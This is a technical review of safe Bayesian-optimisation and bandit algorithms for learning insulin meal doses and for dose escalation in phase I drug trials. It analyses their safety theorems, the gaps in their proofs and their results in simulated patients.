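The invented patient has a safe path from 4 units. Glucose falls from 145 to 112.5 mg/dL as the dose rises from 4 to 4.81 units. With $\epsilon = 10$, glucose on this path is closest to a limit at 4 units, where it is 25 mg/dL below the reduced upper limit of 170. The proof shows that each expansion covers at least this margin divided by $L$, which is half a unit when $L$ is 50, so two expansions are enough to reach the ideal dose. A seed of 3.2 units has no safe path with the same $\epsilon$, because it would leave glucose at 177, above the reduced limit.

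The condition is mild if more insulin always lowers glucose. Every dose between the seed and the ideal dose then leaves glucose between the level the seed produces and the target, so a safe path exists whenever both levels are more than $\epsilon$ inside the limits.

The extra regret is constant, but its size is unknown. The proof shows that TACO can reach its third step only finitely many times, but it doesn't give a usable value for $N_z$. It also counts the regret in each of those rounds as the full $\overline{T}$, which is far too high. When the confidence intervals hold, ESCADA gives only safe doses, so its error in any round is at most 67.5 mg/dL, the distance from the target to the upper limit.

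A more serious restriction is that the third theorem covers only one context, a patient who eats the same meal from the same starting glucose every time. Demirel and colleagues say that extending it to mixed meals would require further assumptions about how regularly different contexts occur. The safety theorem is not limited to a single context. Regret had received little attention in the field generally, and even in 2024 Losalka and Scarlett described keeping total regret low under a safety constraint as largely unexplored.

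### Results on 30 simulated patients

Demirel and colleagues tested each method on 10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children, with 30 meals per patient and 15 doses per meal, for a total of 13,500 doses per method. The algorithm learned each meal from scratch in the single-meal setting and pooled the patient's readings from all 30 meals in the many-meals setting.

Demirel's code repository stores the simulator's output for each combination of patient, meal and dose in the experiments. A simulated patient's underlying response to the same meal and dose is therefore the same every time, and no insulin is left over from the previous meal. The theory assumes both conditions.

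The team also tested a version that explores by Thompson sampling. It draws one possible glucose curve at random from the Gaussian process and gives the dose that would come closest to the target if that curve were true. The table shows how often each method caused hypoglycaemia and hyperglycaemia, as a percentage of doses.

| Method | Single meal: low | Single meal: high | Many meals: low | Many meals: high |
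|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned calculator | 6.14 | 14.3 | – | – |
| Tuned calculator | 0.21 | 0 | – | – |
| TACO, no safety rule | 1.75 | 4.9 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| ESCADA, untuned seeds | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| ESCADA, tuned seeds | 0.07 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Thompson sampling, no safety rule | 2.16 | 4.6 | 1.07 | 0.3 |
| Safe Thompson sampling, untuned seeds | 0.29 | 3.1 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| Safe Thompson sampling, tuned seeds | 0.04 | 0.2 | – | – |

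In the single-meal setting, the safety rule cut hypoglycaemia to less than a fifth of TACO's rate and hyperglycaemia to less than a third. ESCADA achieved this even though the untuned calculator often supplied unsafe seeds, which violates the safety theorem's condition. Demirel and colleagues plot the successive doses for three meals with unsafe first doses, and the doses move steadily into the safe range.

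The tuned calculator, which does no learning, caused fewer lows and fewer highs than ESCADA did with untuned seeds, so good settings helped more than the algorithm in this test. When ESCADA started from the tuned settings, it improved on them in most respects. It reduced hypoglycaemia from 0.21 to 0.07 per cent and average glucose from 123.7 to 116.1 mg/dL, closer to the target of 112.5. The standard deviation fell from 18.1 to 12.5.

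But hyperglycaemia rose from zero to 0.2 per cent, or about 27 doses. None of the tuned seeds had caused hyperglycaemia, so either the expansion rule certified some doses that were too small, or noise pushed some readings above 180.

The many-meals results are less favourable to the safety rule. TACO caused lows in 0.10 per cent of 13,500 doses, or about 14, and ESCADA in 0.05 per cent, or about seven. Both had the same rate of highs. The methods without the safety rule also had lower regret, because the rule blocks a good dose until there is enough evidence for it. The rule helped Thompson sampling much more, cutting its rate of hypoglycaemia from 1.07 to 0.07 per cent, presumably because random draws lead to more uncertain doses than TACO's choices do.

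Safe Thompson sampling is about as safe as ESCADA overall, but Demirel and colleagues prefer ESCADA for medical use. Thompson sampling is random, so it can recommend different doses for the same meal and patient history, and a doctor would have no explanation for the difference. Demirel and colleagues also did not prove a regret bound for the Thompson version.

### Adults and children

The averages hide a large difference between age groups, which the appendix reports for the single-meal setting. These are the rates of hypoglycaemia, again in per cent of doses:

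| Method | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned calculator | 0 | 0 | 18.4 |
| TACO, no safety rule | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| ESCADA, untuned seeds | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| ESCADA, tuned seeds | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The untuned calculator never caused hypoglycaemia in the 20 adults and adolescents, so their seeds were safe for the lower limit. In these patients, TACO caused roughly 160 lows in 9,000 doses and ESCADA caused none, which is the clearest evidence that the safety rule works.

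All of ESCADA's lows were in children, where about a third of the untuned seeds were unsafe, with 18 per cent causing hypoglycaemia and 14 per cent hyperglycaemia. With tuned seeds, all of its out-of-range results were also in children, including the roughly 27 cases of hyperglycaemia. This is probably because one unit of insulin has a larger effect on a child, since children use less insulin per day and so have higher correction factors. A slope limit that is cautious for an adult could therefore be too low for a child.

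The appendix also reports runs with a different target for each group. Raising the adults' target to 140 mg/dL caused no hypoglycaemia, but hyperglycaemia rose from 0.7 to 5.4 per cent of doses for ESCADA with untuned seeds. A clinician who accepts more hyperglycaemia can raise the target for extra protection against lows.

### Whether the safety theorem covers the program

The safety theorem relies on the multiplier from the original SafeOpt paper, which for the invented patient already gives a margin of about 355 standard deviations in the second round. The simulation code used a much smaller multiplier. In an earlier version of the experiments, with a target of 125 mg/dL, Demirel and colleagues fixed $\beta_n$, the squared multiplier, at 10 in every round, which gives a margin of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, standard deviations. The published paper gives no value for $\beta$ or $L$, and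 its checklist refers readers to the code for the remaining settings.

The theorem therefore does not cover a program that uses 3.2. If the model is correct, a margin of 3.2 misses the true value in about 0.16 per cent of individual predictions, but no proof extends this to a whole run.

With the theorem's multiplier of 355, ESCADA could not certify any new dose. After 15 readings at the same dose, the standard deviation there is about 2.6 mg/dL, so the interval would extend more than 900 mg/dL on each side, and it has to fit between 70 and 180 mg/dL. ESCADA would therefore give the calculator's dose at every meal, which is safe if the calculator is safe, but it would not learn better doses.

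The SafeOpt multiplier also does not suit the Gaussian noise in ESCADA's problem statement. Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier would be the natural replacement, but it is at least 5.7 for the invented patient, still well above 3.2. The low rates of hypoglycaemia therefore show how a rule of thumb performed in one simulator, and the theorem adds little to that evidence.

### SALE-LTS, the linear version

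ESCADA had a simpler relative. Demirel, Ozdemir and Tekin (2021), in *Safe Linear Leveling Bandits*, assumed that glucose after a meal is a weighted sum of the context and the dose. Their algorithm, SALE-LTS, learns the weights, which for insulin means three numbers:

$$\text{glucose} = \theta_1 \times \text{carbohydrate} + \theta_2 \times \text{starting glucose} + \theta_3 \times \text{dose}$$

The bolus calculator implies a formula of this kind. For the invented patient, $\theta_1$ is 4, $\theta_2$ is 1 and $\theta_3$ is −40, so the correction factor is 40 and the carbohydrate ratio is 40/4 = 10 g per unit. SALE-LTS in effect estimates the calculator's settings from the patient's readings.

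To decide what is safe, it forms a confidence region around the estimated weights $\hat\theta$ and allows a dose only if every set of weights in the region keeps glucose within both limits. With $x$ for the context and dose together, this comes to

$$x^T\hat\theta - \beta_t\sqrt{x^T V_t^{-1}x} \ge 70 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x^T\hat\theta + \beta_t\sqrt{x^T V_t^{-1}x} \le 180$$

The matrix $V_t$ summarises the meals and doses so far, and the square root plays the same role as the standard deviation in a Gaussian process. The algorithm needs no slope limit or step-by-step expansion. A reading from any meal improves the estimate of the three weights, so it can enlarge the safe sets of all meals. To choose a dose, the algorithm draws random weights near the estimate, as in Thompson sampling, and gives the safe dose that would bring blood glucose closest to the target if those weights were correct.

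Apart from linearity, the theory assumes that the weights and inputs have a known maximum size and that the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. It also needs a safe seed in every round and, for each context, a dose that reaches the target even if the weights are slightly different. Under these assumptions, Demirel and colleagues state a regret bound for $T$ rounds and $d$ weights that grows as

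$$T^{1/2}\,\log^{3/2}T \cdot d^{3/2}\,\log^{1/2}d$$

This matches the earlier result for linear Thompson sampling without a safety rule. It also allows the meal to change from round to round, which ESCADA's third theorem does not.

One step in the proof is invalid, though. The paper shows that the algorithm can give only a limited number of doses whose outcomes are still very uncertain, and concludes that, after those rounds, no possible dose has a very uncertain outcome. But an algorithm that repeats the same dose for the same meal could stay within that limit while learning almost nothing about other doses. This step is needed for the regret bound but not for the safety guarantee.

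The experiment used 30 patients and 30 meals in rotation, as in ESCADA's many-meals setting, but with tuned calculators as seeds. The rates are percentages of doses.

| Method | First dose for each meal: low | First dose for each meal: high | All doses: low | All doses: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned calculator | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Linear version without safety rule | 19.0 | 5.4 | 2.26 | 0.86 |
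| SALE-LTS | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.007 |

The safety rule made the most difference at the start, when the unsafe version caused hypoglycaemia with almost one dose in five. It also reduced regret during roughly the first 100 rounds, because it kept the algorithm close to seeds that were already good. In ESCADA's many-meals test, which used untuned seeds, the rule increased regret.

Over the whole run, SALE-LTS caused about eight lows and one high in 13,500 doses, with an average glucose of 114.9 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 9.9. These results can't be compared directly with ESCADA's, because ESCADA's many-meals test did not use tuned seeds. But a model with three numbers did so well that the experiments give little reason to prefer a Gaussian process. That more flexible model could still help if real responses curve in ways a linear model misses. The simulator's equations are also nonlinear,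 so the linear safety theorem does not strictly cover these runs.

### The comparison with a clinical dietician

Both papers also compare their algorithm with human experts. For ESCADA, Demirel and colleagues used five virtual adult patients. For each patient, they gave a clinician and ESCADA the same 20 examples, each consisting of a meal, a dose and the resulting glucose, and asked both for doses for the same 20 new meals. The paper's acknowledgements identify this clinician as a clinical dietician at a training hospital in Istanbul, working on a project supervised by a professor of internal diseases. The dietician did slightly worse than the bolus calculator, and ESCADA did clearly better than both.

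The published paper shows these results only as a plot. *Safe Linear Leveling Bandits* describes an experiment of the same design, with "clinicians" in the plural, and gives numbers for 100 test meals:

| Who chose the dose | In range | Above 180 mg/dL | Below 70 mg/dL | Average glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 59% | 41% | 0 | 176 |
| Calculator, not fine-tuned | 85% | 15% | 0 | 158 |
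| SALE-LTS | 92% | 8% | 0 | 147 |

The clinicians' errors all left blood glucose too high, as one would expect from people cautious about hypoglycaemia. They had to infer a dose from 20 rows of data about a patient they could not question or see again, a task that clearly favours an algorithm that fits curves to data. In a clinic, they would more likely adjust the calculator's settings and review the results at the next visit.

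The experiment also tests prediction more than safe exploration. Demirel and colleagues did not update SALE-LTS during the 20 test meals, so it never had to choose a dose to gain information.

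## Learning meal doses when low glucose is the only hard limit

ESCADA's safety theorem requires a seed that already puts the patient in range at every meal, and in practice a bolus calculator has to supply it. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's method needs no calculator settings. Because it only sets a lower limit on glucose, it can start from 0.5 units and work upwards.

### Two models and a logarithmic barrier

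The method fits two Gaussian processes to the patient's record. One predicts $f^0$, the total penalty for a dose, summed over the CGM readings in the six hours after the meal. The other predicts $f^1$, which equals the lowest reading after the post-meal peak minus 70 and must not be negative.

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle combine the two models in one formula for the next dose:

$$d_n = \arg\min_d \ \Big[\alpha^0(d) - \tau \ln\big(\mu^1_{n-1}(d) - \beta_n\,\sigma^1_{n-1}(d)\big)\Big]$$

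The first term, $\alpha^0$, is any ordinary acquisition rule for the cost. They use the lower confidence bound on the cost, which is optimistic in the same way as GP-UCB because a low cost is good. The expression inside the logarithm is the lower confidence bound on $f^1$, and $\tau$ is a small positive number. (Their papers write the multiplier as $\sqrt{\beta_n}$.)

As the lower bound on $f^1$ approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the expression becomes very large. At or below zero the logarithm is undefined, so the algorithm cannot choose that dose. The idea comes from interior-point methods, a standard family of optimisation algorithms that keep every trial solution strictly inside the constraints.

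The table applies the formula to the invented patient after the four meals at 4 units, with β = 2. For simplicity, the cost is the distance between predicted glucose and 112.5 mg/dL.

| Dose (units) | Cost | Lower bound minus 70 | Cost plus barrier, τ = 0.1 | Cost plus barrier, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 32.5 | 65.1 | 32.1 | −9.3 |
| 4.40 | 16.5 | 26.9 | 16.2 | −16.4 |
| 4.60 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 8.3 | −9.8 |
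| 4.66 | 6.1 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.4 |
| 4.81 | 0.1 | −13.3 | not allowed | not allowed |

With τ = 10, the algorithm gives 4.4 units, which keeps the lower bound well above the limit. With τ = 0.1, it gives 4.66 units, and the lower bound is less than half a mg/dL above the limit. A small τ therefore adds almost no margin, and nearly all the protection comes from β. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle used τ = 0.1 in their first insulin experiment, though their cost function was on a different scale.

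The barrier allows essentially the same doses that Berkenkamp and colleagues certify without a slope limit, but this algorithm chooses among them differently. It never looks for expanders, so its safe set grows only as a side effect of searching for a lower cost. That is usually enough for insulin when the starting dose is too small, because better doses then lie towards the upper edge of the set.

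### The safety theorem

The theorem assumes a starting dose that is known to be safe and a multiplier at least as large as the one from Chowdhury and Gopalan. For any acquisition rule $\alpha^0$, every dose that the formula selects then satisfies

$$P\big(f^1(d_n) \ge 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The proof takes two steps.

1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the confidence bounds are valid, so $f^1(d) \ge \mu^1_{n-1}(d) - \beta_n\sigma^1_{n-1}(d)$ for every dose in every round.
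2. Only positive numbers have a logarithm, so the dose that the formula selects must have $\mu^1_{n-1}(d_n) - \beta_n\sigma^1_{n-1}(d_n) > 0$.

Together they give $f^1(d_n) > 0$, and because the first step covers all rounds at once, the result holds for the whole run.

The theorem covers only safety. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle want the algorithm to find the best dose it can reach safely from its starting point, but they do not prove that it will or show how many meals it would need.

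Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization*, use the same kind of barrier to tune simulated controllers, including one for adaptive cruise control. With $q$ constraints, their guarantee holds with probability $(1-\delta)^q$, assuming the constraints are independent. Adding an upper glucose limit to the insulin method would break that assumption, because one dose moves the whole glucose curve.

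### Ten patients and identical meals

In the first experiment, ten virtual adults from the UVA/Padova simulator each ate the same 80 g meal up to 15 times. The algorithm could choose any bolus from 0 to 20 units, and basal insulin stayed at its preset rate for the six hours after each meal. Both models initially predicted zero at every dose, which for $f^1$ means a lowest reading of 70. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle chose the kernel settings beforehand and kept them fixed.

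The algorithm found the best dose within five meals for all ten patients. The best dose for the first patient was about 6 units. True glucose stayed above 70 mg/dL at every meal, and the CGM readings below 70 came from sensor noise.

Sensor noise may have helped avoid hypoglycaemia, because it biases the lowest reading downwards and the algorithm therefore tends to stop at a smaller dose than safety requires. The experiment also had at most 150 meals. If meals were independent, 150 without hypoglycaemia would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 2 per cent.

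Getting from 0.5 to 6 units by the fifth meal means raising the dose by about 1.4 units per meal on average. Whether such steps are safe depends on the kernel. Half a unit leaves the invented patient at 285 mg/dL. Suppose the model starts from a guess of 70 with a standard deviation of 40, and β is 2. With the kernel from the earlier examples, where similarity falls off over about one unit, this reading certifies doses up to 1.9 units. If similarity fell off over four units, the same reading would certify doses up to just over 6.1 units, and the largest would take the patient's glucose to about 59.

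The algorithm used the same kernel settings for all ten adults, so it worked without being tuned to each patient. But the experiment included no children, and ESCADA's results suggest that a fixed-size step is most likely to go wrong in children.

### Weaker ways to handle the constraint

Krishnamoorthy and Doyle ran three other methods on the same task. One, from a 2014 paper by Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, multiplies each dose's acquisition score by its *probability of feasibility*, the model's probability that the dose meets the constraint. This lowers the score of a risky dose without ruling it out. After the four meals at 4 units, the model predicts a 6 per cent chance that 4.81 units would take the invented patient below 70, so that dose loses only 6 per cent of its score.

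The discount is weakest where the model has no data. With a smooth kernel and a starting guess of exactly 70 for the lowest reading, a very large untried dose has about an even chance of meeting the glucose limit under the model, so it keeps about half its score. In the simulation, the method eventually converged on the best dose, but it first gave the first patient some doses large enough, according to Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, to have killed a real person.

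A method by Pourmohamad and Lee also uses a logarithmic barrier, but takes the logarithm of the predicted value instead of its lower bound. With one constraint, it minimises

$$\mu^0(d) - \sigma^0(d)^2\left(\ln \mu^1(d) - \frac{\sigma^1(d)^2}{2\,\mu^1(d)^2}\right)$$

Uncertainty about $f^1$ increases the penalty on a dose but never excludes it. For the invented patient, a dose of 5.5 units has a predicted glucose of 85 and a 35 per cent chance of causing hypoglycaemia. This barrier allows the dose because the prediction is above 70. In the insulin simulation, the method caused severe hypoglycaemia in its second round, although it too later found the best dose.

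The method of Berkenkamp and colleagues kept the patient safe and performed much like the new barrier method, which Krishnamoorthy and Doyle therefore describe as an alternative implementation of the earlier one. The two methods differed more on an artificial problem with two constraints. With fixed kernel settings, the Berkenkamp method kept testing points in a narrow band where the cost was still slightly uncertain. It reached the optimum only when the kernel settings were re-estimated after each reading, which Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately avoid.

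Some evidence from outside medicine supports leaving out explicit expansion of the safe set. *Risk-Aware Continuous Control with Neural Contextual Bandits* (2023) reports that an optimistic acquisition rule confined to the safe set performed better than SafeOpt's original exploration strategy.

### Three weeks of varied meals

In the second experiment, which was closer to daily life, ten virtual adults ate three meals a day of randomly varying size for three weeks, or about 630 meals. The context was the meal-size category, such as small or large, and the glucose level before eating. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle also changed the objective from the sum of penalties to the height of the glucose peak after the meal.

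If no dose passes the safety test in some context, the algorithm gives the safe starting dose. An empty safe set is a practical problem for these methods. *Risk-Aware Continuous Control with Neural Contextual Bandits* notes that a large β or noisy readings can cause it, and proposes taking the action with the smallest estimated violation. Falling back on a very small bolus is safer against hypoglycaemia, but it leaves the patient with high glucose after that meal.

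Time in range improved over the three weeks. Glucose fell just below 70 mg/dL five times, on three days in one patient and two days in another, but never below 54. In this paper, Krishnamoorthy and Doyle count these five drops as mild hypoglycaemia and do not attribute them to sensor noise.

The new objective makes such episodes more likely. If more insulin always lowers the whole glucose curve, as Townsend and colleagues proved for a standard small model, then it also lowers the peak. The dose with the lowest peak is therefore the largest one allowed, and at that dose the lowest glucose value is exactly 70. As the confidence intervals narrow, the algorithm moves closer to this limit. With an objective that also penalised low readings, or one with a target such as ESCADA's, the algorithm could settle at a smaller dose.

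Five episodes in 630 meals is a rate of 0.8 per cent, or about nine a year at three meals a day. Whether this is compatible with the theorem depends on what "with high probability" means. If δ is 1 per cent and the guarantee applies to each dose separately, about six episodes in 630 meals are allowed, so five is consistent with it. If the guarantee instead applies to each patient's whole run, as the proof allows, two or more failures among ten patients should happen less than 0.5 per cent of the time, so two would be good evidence that some premise of the theorem did not hold. With δ at 10 per cent, two or more failures would happen about a quarter of the time.

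The five episodes were also concentrated in two of the ten patients. If each episode had been equally likely to occur in any patient, the chance of all five falling in only one or two patients would be about 1.4 per cent. It seems more likely that the model suited those two patients less well. Possible reasons are the shared kernel settings and insulin left over from the previous bolus, which the ordinary bolus calculator subtracts but the context here omits.

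The lows were reassuringly shallow, but the theorem does not guarantee this, because it limits only how often glucose may fall below 70, not how far.

### One standard deviation or many

The main text of the second paper uses a margin of one standard deviation, $\mu^1 - \sigma^1 \ge 0$, for both the safe region and the barrier, but the theorem's assumption, its proof and the algorithm in the appendix all include the multiplier on the standard deviation. If the program left out the multiplier, the second step of the proof would fail, because a dose could pass the barrier while its valid lower bound was below zero.

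For the invented patient after the four meals at 4 units, the choice of multiplier changes the largest allowed dose considerably:

| Multiplier β | Largest allowed dose (units) | Chance of glucose below 70 at that dose, according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05 | 16% |
| 2 | 4.66 | 2.3% |
| 5.9 (Chowdhury and Gopalan, δ = 1%) | 4.25 | Practically zero |

The last row assumes $B = 2$, which was plausible because the earlier examples measured the patient's response as a departure from the calculator's line. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle start from zero, so $B$ has to cover the whole of $f^1$. Without insulin the invented patient ends at 305 mg/dL, or 235 above the limit. With a starting standard deviation of 40, $B$ must be at least 235/40, or nearly 6, which makes β almost 10. Using no prior knowledge of the patient makes the method easier to use but greatly widens the margin that the theorem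 requires.

The single standard deviation may only be a slip in the text. The same passage also mistakenly maximises an expression that grows without limit at the edge of the safe region, which would push doses towards the edge. The algorithm in the appendix minimises this expression, as the first paper does. Even so, a reader cannot infer from the theorem what margin protected the simulated patients. Fiedler and colleagues found that programs of this type typically use heuristic margins that invalidate the guarantees.

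### A second simulator and the time of day

The full journal version, *Safe and Personalized Meal Bolus Calculator for Type-1 Diabetes Using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), tests the contextual method on the ten UVA/Padova adults and on 50 more virtual patients based on the Hovorka model, which uses different equations for glucose and insulin. According to the paper, the algorithm quickly learned the best bolus for announced meals from CGM data alone and kept the patients safe.

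The method also worked in a second simulator, so it is less likely to depend on quirks of the first. The tests ran in open-loop mode, meaning no controller adjusted insulin between meals. This makes them more demanding in one respect, because a controller that cuts basal insulin when glucose falls can hide the effect of an excessive bolus. But the patients announced their meals, so the tests do not show what happens when someone forgets.

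Krishnamoorthy and Doyle also mention two tests of how the algorithm handles changes within a patient. In the first of their 2022 papers, they say they had tested its robustness to variations in insulin sensitivity and would present the results later. In the second paper, they report a successful test with daily patterns, in which they added mealtime to the context. This lets the algorithm learn, for example, that the same meal needs more insulin at breakfast than at dinner, but it leaves fewer closely comparable readings for each meal. They returned to the subject in *Personalized Meal Bolus Calculator for Type-1 Diabetes Accounting for Diurnal Effects* (2025). Mealtime can account only for changes that recur every day, so the context would not reflect an illness that alters insulin sensitivity for a week.

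One suggestion is to supplement the 70 mg/dL limit with the symptoms a patient feels. This could help distinguish real lows from sensor noise, but not in people who no longer notice the warning signs, who are among those most at risk.

Nothing in the two Gaussian processes requires insulin to lower glucose. In *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn that models learned from data can contradict physiology in this way and lead to unsafe doses. The risk is greatest when the model has data from only a few meals. Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's model of $f^1$ combines a smooth kernel with a linear one, and a linear kernel with a starting guess of zero describes straight lines through zero. The invented patient's first reading, 215 mg/dL above the limit at 0.5 units, would fit a line that rises by 430 mg/dL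 per unit. On its own, the linear part would predict that more insulin raises glucose, until readings at larger doses corrected it. Cai and colleagues prevent this by requiring predicted glucose to fall as the insulin dose rises.

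## Safe dose ranges in early drug trials

Doctors running the first human trials of a drug also have to raise the dose without knowing how much is too much. In a phase I cancer trial, each patient normally receives one dose level, and the doctors record a yes or no for whether it causes a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect that the trial's rules class as medically unacceptable.

Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, define the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) as the dose γ at which a chosen proportion θ of patients have such a reaction:

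$$P(\text{toxicity} \mid \text{dose} = \gamma) = \theta$$

Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019), in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, give 20 to 35 per cent as the usual range for θ, the target probability of toxicity. That would be very high for insulin dosing, but the patients in these trials typically have advanced cancer and no standard treatment left. Trials set θ lower when the toxicity could be fatal. Trials aim for the highest tolerable dose because toxicity shows within one treatment cycle of three to six weeks, whereas tumour shrinkage or longer survival takes months to measure. Most designs assume that a larger dose works better.

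### Three patients at a time, or a model

Most phase I trials use the 3+3 design. Three patients take the lowest dose, and if none has a toxic reaction, the next three take the next dose up. If one reacts, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them reacts. If two or more patients react at a dose, the trial ends, and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose (MTD).

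If a dose is toxic to a proportion $p$ of patients, the design moves past it with probability $(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^5$. This is 17 per cent for a dose that harms half of patients and only 71 per cent for one that harms a fifth, so the design is neither especially safe nor accurate. Wheeler and colleagues object that it does not use data from other doses and has no stated target for toxicity.

They recommend the continual reassessment method (CRM), which fits one curve to all the data. Clinicians first guess the probability of a toxic reaction at each dose. A common version of the model then raises every guess $p_i$ to the same power $a$, which starts at about 1 and changes as results arrive. Suppose the guesses for five doses are 12, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent and the target is 30 per cent, so the third dose looks best at first. If reactions are rarer than expected and $a$ rises to 1.5, the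 estimates become 4.2, 8.9, 16.4, 25.3 and 35.4 per cent, and the fourth dose is now closest to the target.

The basic CRM acts on these estimates without any margin for uncertainty. Because a single number sets the whole curve, results at low doses also change the estimates for much higher doses that nobody has taken. Some statisticians therefore add a rule against skipping untested doses. If patients have taken only the first two doses in the example, the next group gets the third, even though the model selects the fourth. The rule limits the size of a step much as SafeOpt's slope limit does, but it comes with no proof that the next dose is safe.

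### Escalation with overdose control

Escalation with overdose control (EWOC) adds the missing margin. After each result, it computes a probability distribution for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and gives the next patient the dose with probability α of exceeding it. Toxicity rises with dose in this model, so a dose exceeds the MTD exactly when its toxicity exceeds θ. EWOC therefore allows the doses whose upper confidence bound on toxicity is at or below θ. These doses form a safe set as defined in the earlier sections.

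If the distribution for the MTD is roughly normal, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the next dose is $m - \beta s$, where α determines the multiplier β. Suppose the best estimate of the MTD is 300 mg:

| Permitted overdose probability α | Multiplier β | Dose if $s$ = 80 mg | Dose if $s$ = 40 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2 | 140 mg | 220 mg |
| 25% | 0.67 | 246 mg | 273 mg |
| 50% | 0 | 300 mg | 300 mg |

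The first row uses the multiplier from the insulin examples, but trials use much smaller ones. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) describes a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib that allowed a dose if the probability that its toxicity rate exceeded 33 per cent was below 25 per cent. By the end of the trial, that probability was 7.3 per cent for the chosen dose of 750 mg. For the invented insulin patient after the four meals at 4 units, a 25 per cent cap would allow doses up to about 5.3 units, compared with 4.7 units for β = 2.

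The cap also determines how much more heavily an overdose counts than an underdose. Tighiouart and Rogatko show that EWOC's dose is the best choice if each milligram above the MTD is penalized $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times as heavily as each milligram below it. With α at 25 per cent, an overdose counts three times as much as an equal underdose.

Many trials raise α as data accumulate, which makes some sense because the risk of a very large overdose falls as the estimate of the MTD improves. In a 1999 trial of the drug R115777, α rose from 30 to 50 per cent, which left no safety margin by the end, even though the estimate was still poor. After 33 patients, the next dose was 328 mg/m², and the 95 per cent interval for the MTD ran from about 160 to 536 mg/m².

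Raising α can also increase the dose straight after a toxic reaction. Suppose the MTD estimate is 300 mg with a standard deviation of 80 mg, and α is 30 per cent, which gives a dose of 258 mg. The patient has a toxic reaction, and the estimate falls to 290 mg with a standard deviation of 75 mg. If α rises to 35 per cent at the same time, the next patient gets 261 mg. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, call this incoherent escalation and warn that some versions of EWOC can recommend it. Tighiouart and Rogatko prove that it cannot happen when α is fixed.

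### SEEDA's optimistic set

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, treat a trial as a bandit problem. Their algorithm, SEEDA (Safe Efficacy Exploration Dose Allocation), tries to help as many trial patients as possible while keeping average toxicity below θ. Its toxicity model has the same form as the CRM's:

$$p_k(a) = \left(\frac{\tanh d_k + 1}{2}\right)^a$$

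The number in brackets lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the dose label $d_k$. Raising such a number to a higher power makes it smaller, so a larger $a$ means a less toxic drug. SEEDA works out which $a$ would explain the reaction rate at each dose, averages these values with more weight on doses that more patients have taken, and calls the result $\hat a$. It then admits every dose that satisfies

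$$p_k(\hat a + \alpha) \le \theta$$

Here α is a margin of error that shrinks during the trial, not EWOC's overdose probability. SEEDA adds this margin to $\hat a$, so it uses the lowest plausible toxicity for each dose. A cautious set would subtract the margin. The next table compares the two approaches for four doses, with $\hat a = 1$ and a toxicity limit of 35 per cent.

| Estimated toxicity | Lowest plausible, α = 0.5 | Highest plausible, α = 0.5 | Lowest plausible, α = 0.1 | Highest plausible, α = 0.1 |
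|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 32% | 8% | 13% |
| 30% | 16% | 55% | 27% | 34% |
| 45% | 30% | 67% | 42% | 49% |
| 60% | 46% | 77% | 57% | 63% |

Early on, when α is 0.5, SEEDA allows the first three doses, including one that probably harms 45 per cent of patients. A cautious rule allows only the first. By the time α has shrunk to 0.1, SEEDA has dropped the third dose and the cautious rule has added the second, so both allow the first two.

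Shen and colleagues describe the admissible doses as ones that meet the toxicity limit with high confidence, but their lemmas establish this only after a certain number of patients, $t_1$. Before then, the lemmas show only that SEEDA is unlikely to exclude a safe dose. With six doses, a failure probability of 5 per cent, a gap of 0.5 in the formula for $t_1$ and the remaining constant set to a generous 1, $t_1$ is about 4,700, while most early-phase trials have fewer than 100 participants.

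SEEDA also begins by giving every dose once, however toxic it is. In one simulation, the five doses harmed 1, 10, 30, 70 and 95 per cent of patients. SEEDA gave each of the two most toxic doses in 0.33 per cent of its allocations, or one in 300, so it apparently never gave them again after the first round.

### What a limit on average toxicity allows

SEEDA's safety theorem concerns $\bar p_n$, the average toxicity of the doses given to the first $n$ patients. For any $n$, this average is supposed to exceed θ by no more than a small allowance, except with probability δ:

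$$P\big(\bar p_n > \theta + c\,\epsilon^{q}\big) \le \delta$$

Here $c$ and $q$ are constants of the toxicity model. The theorem allows ε to be arbitrarily small, which cannot be right for every $n$. In the simulation above, average toxicity is certain to be 41 per cent after the compulsory first round, well over the limit of 35 per cent. The proof leaves out that round. It also drops the optimistic margin α from the allowance, although SEEDA can admit a dose that exceeds the limit by an amount that depends on α.

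Even a correct theorem of this type would protect individual patients very little, because low doses offset high ones in the average. In Shen and colleagues' main simulation, the six doses harmed 1, 5, 15, 20, 45 and 60 per cent of patients, and the limit was again 35 per cent. SEEDA gave 17 per cent of its doses at the two unsafe levels, yet the average toxicity over all its doses works out at only 20 per cent. Thompson sampling that ignored toxicity when choosing doses gave 46 per cent at the unsafe levels, but its average was 32 per cent, so it would have met the constraint too.

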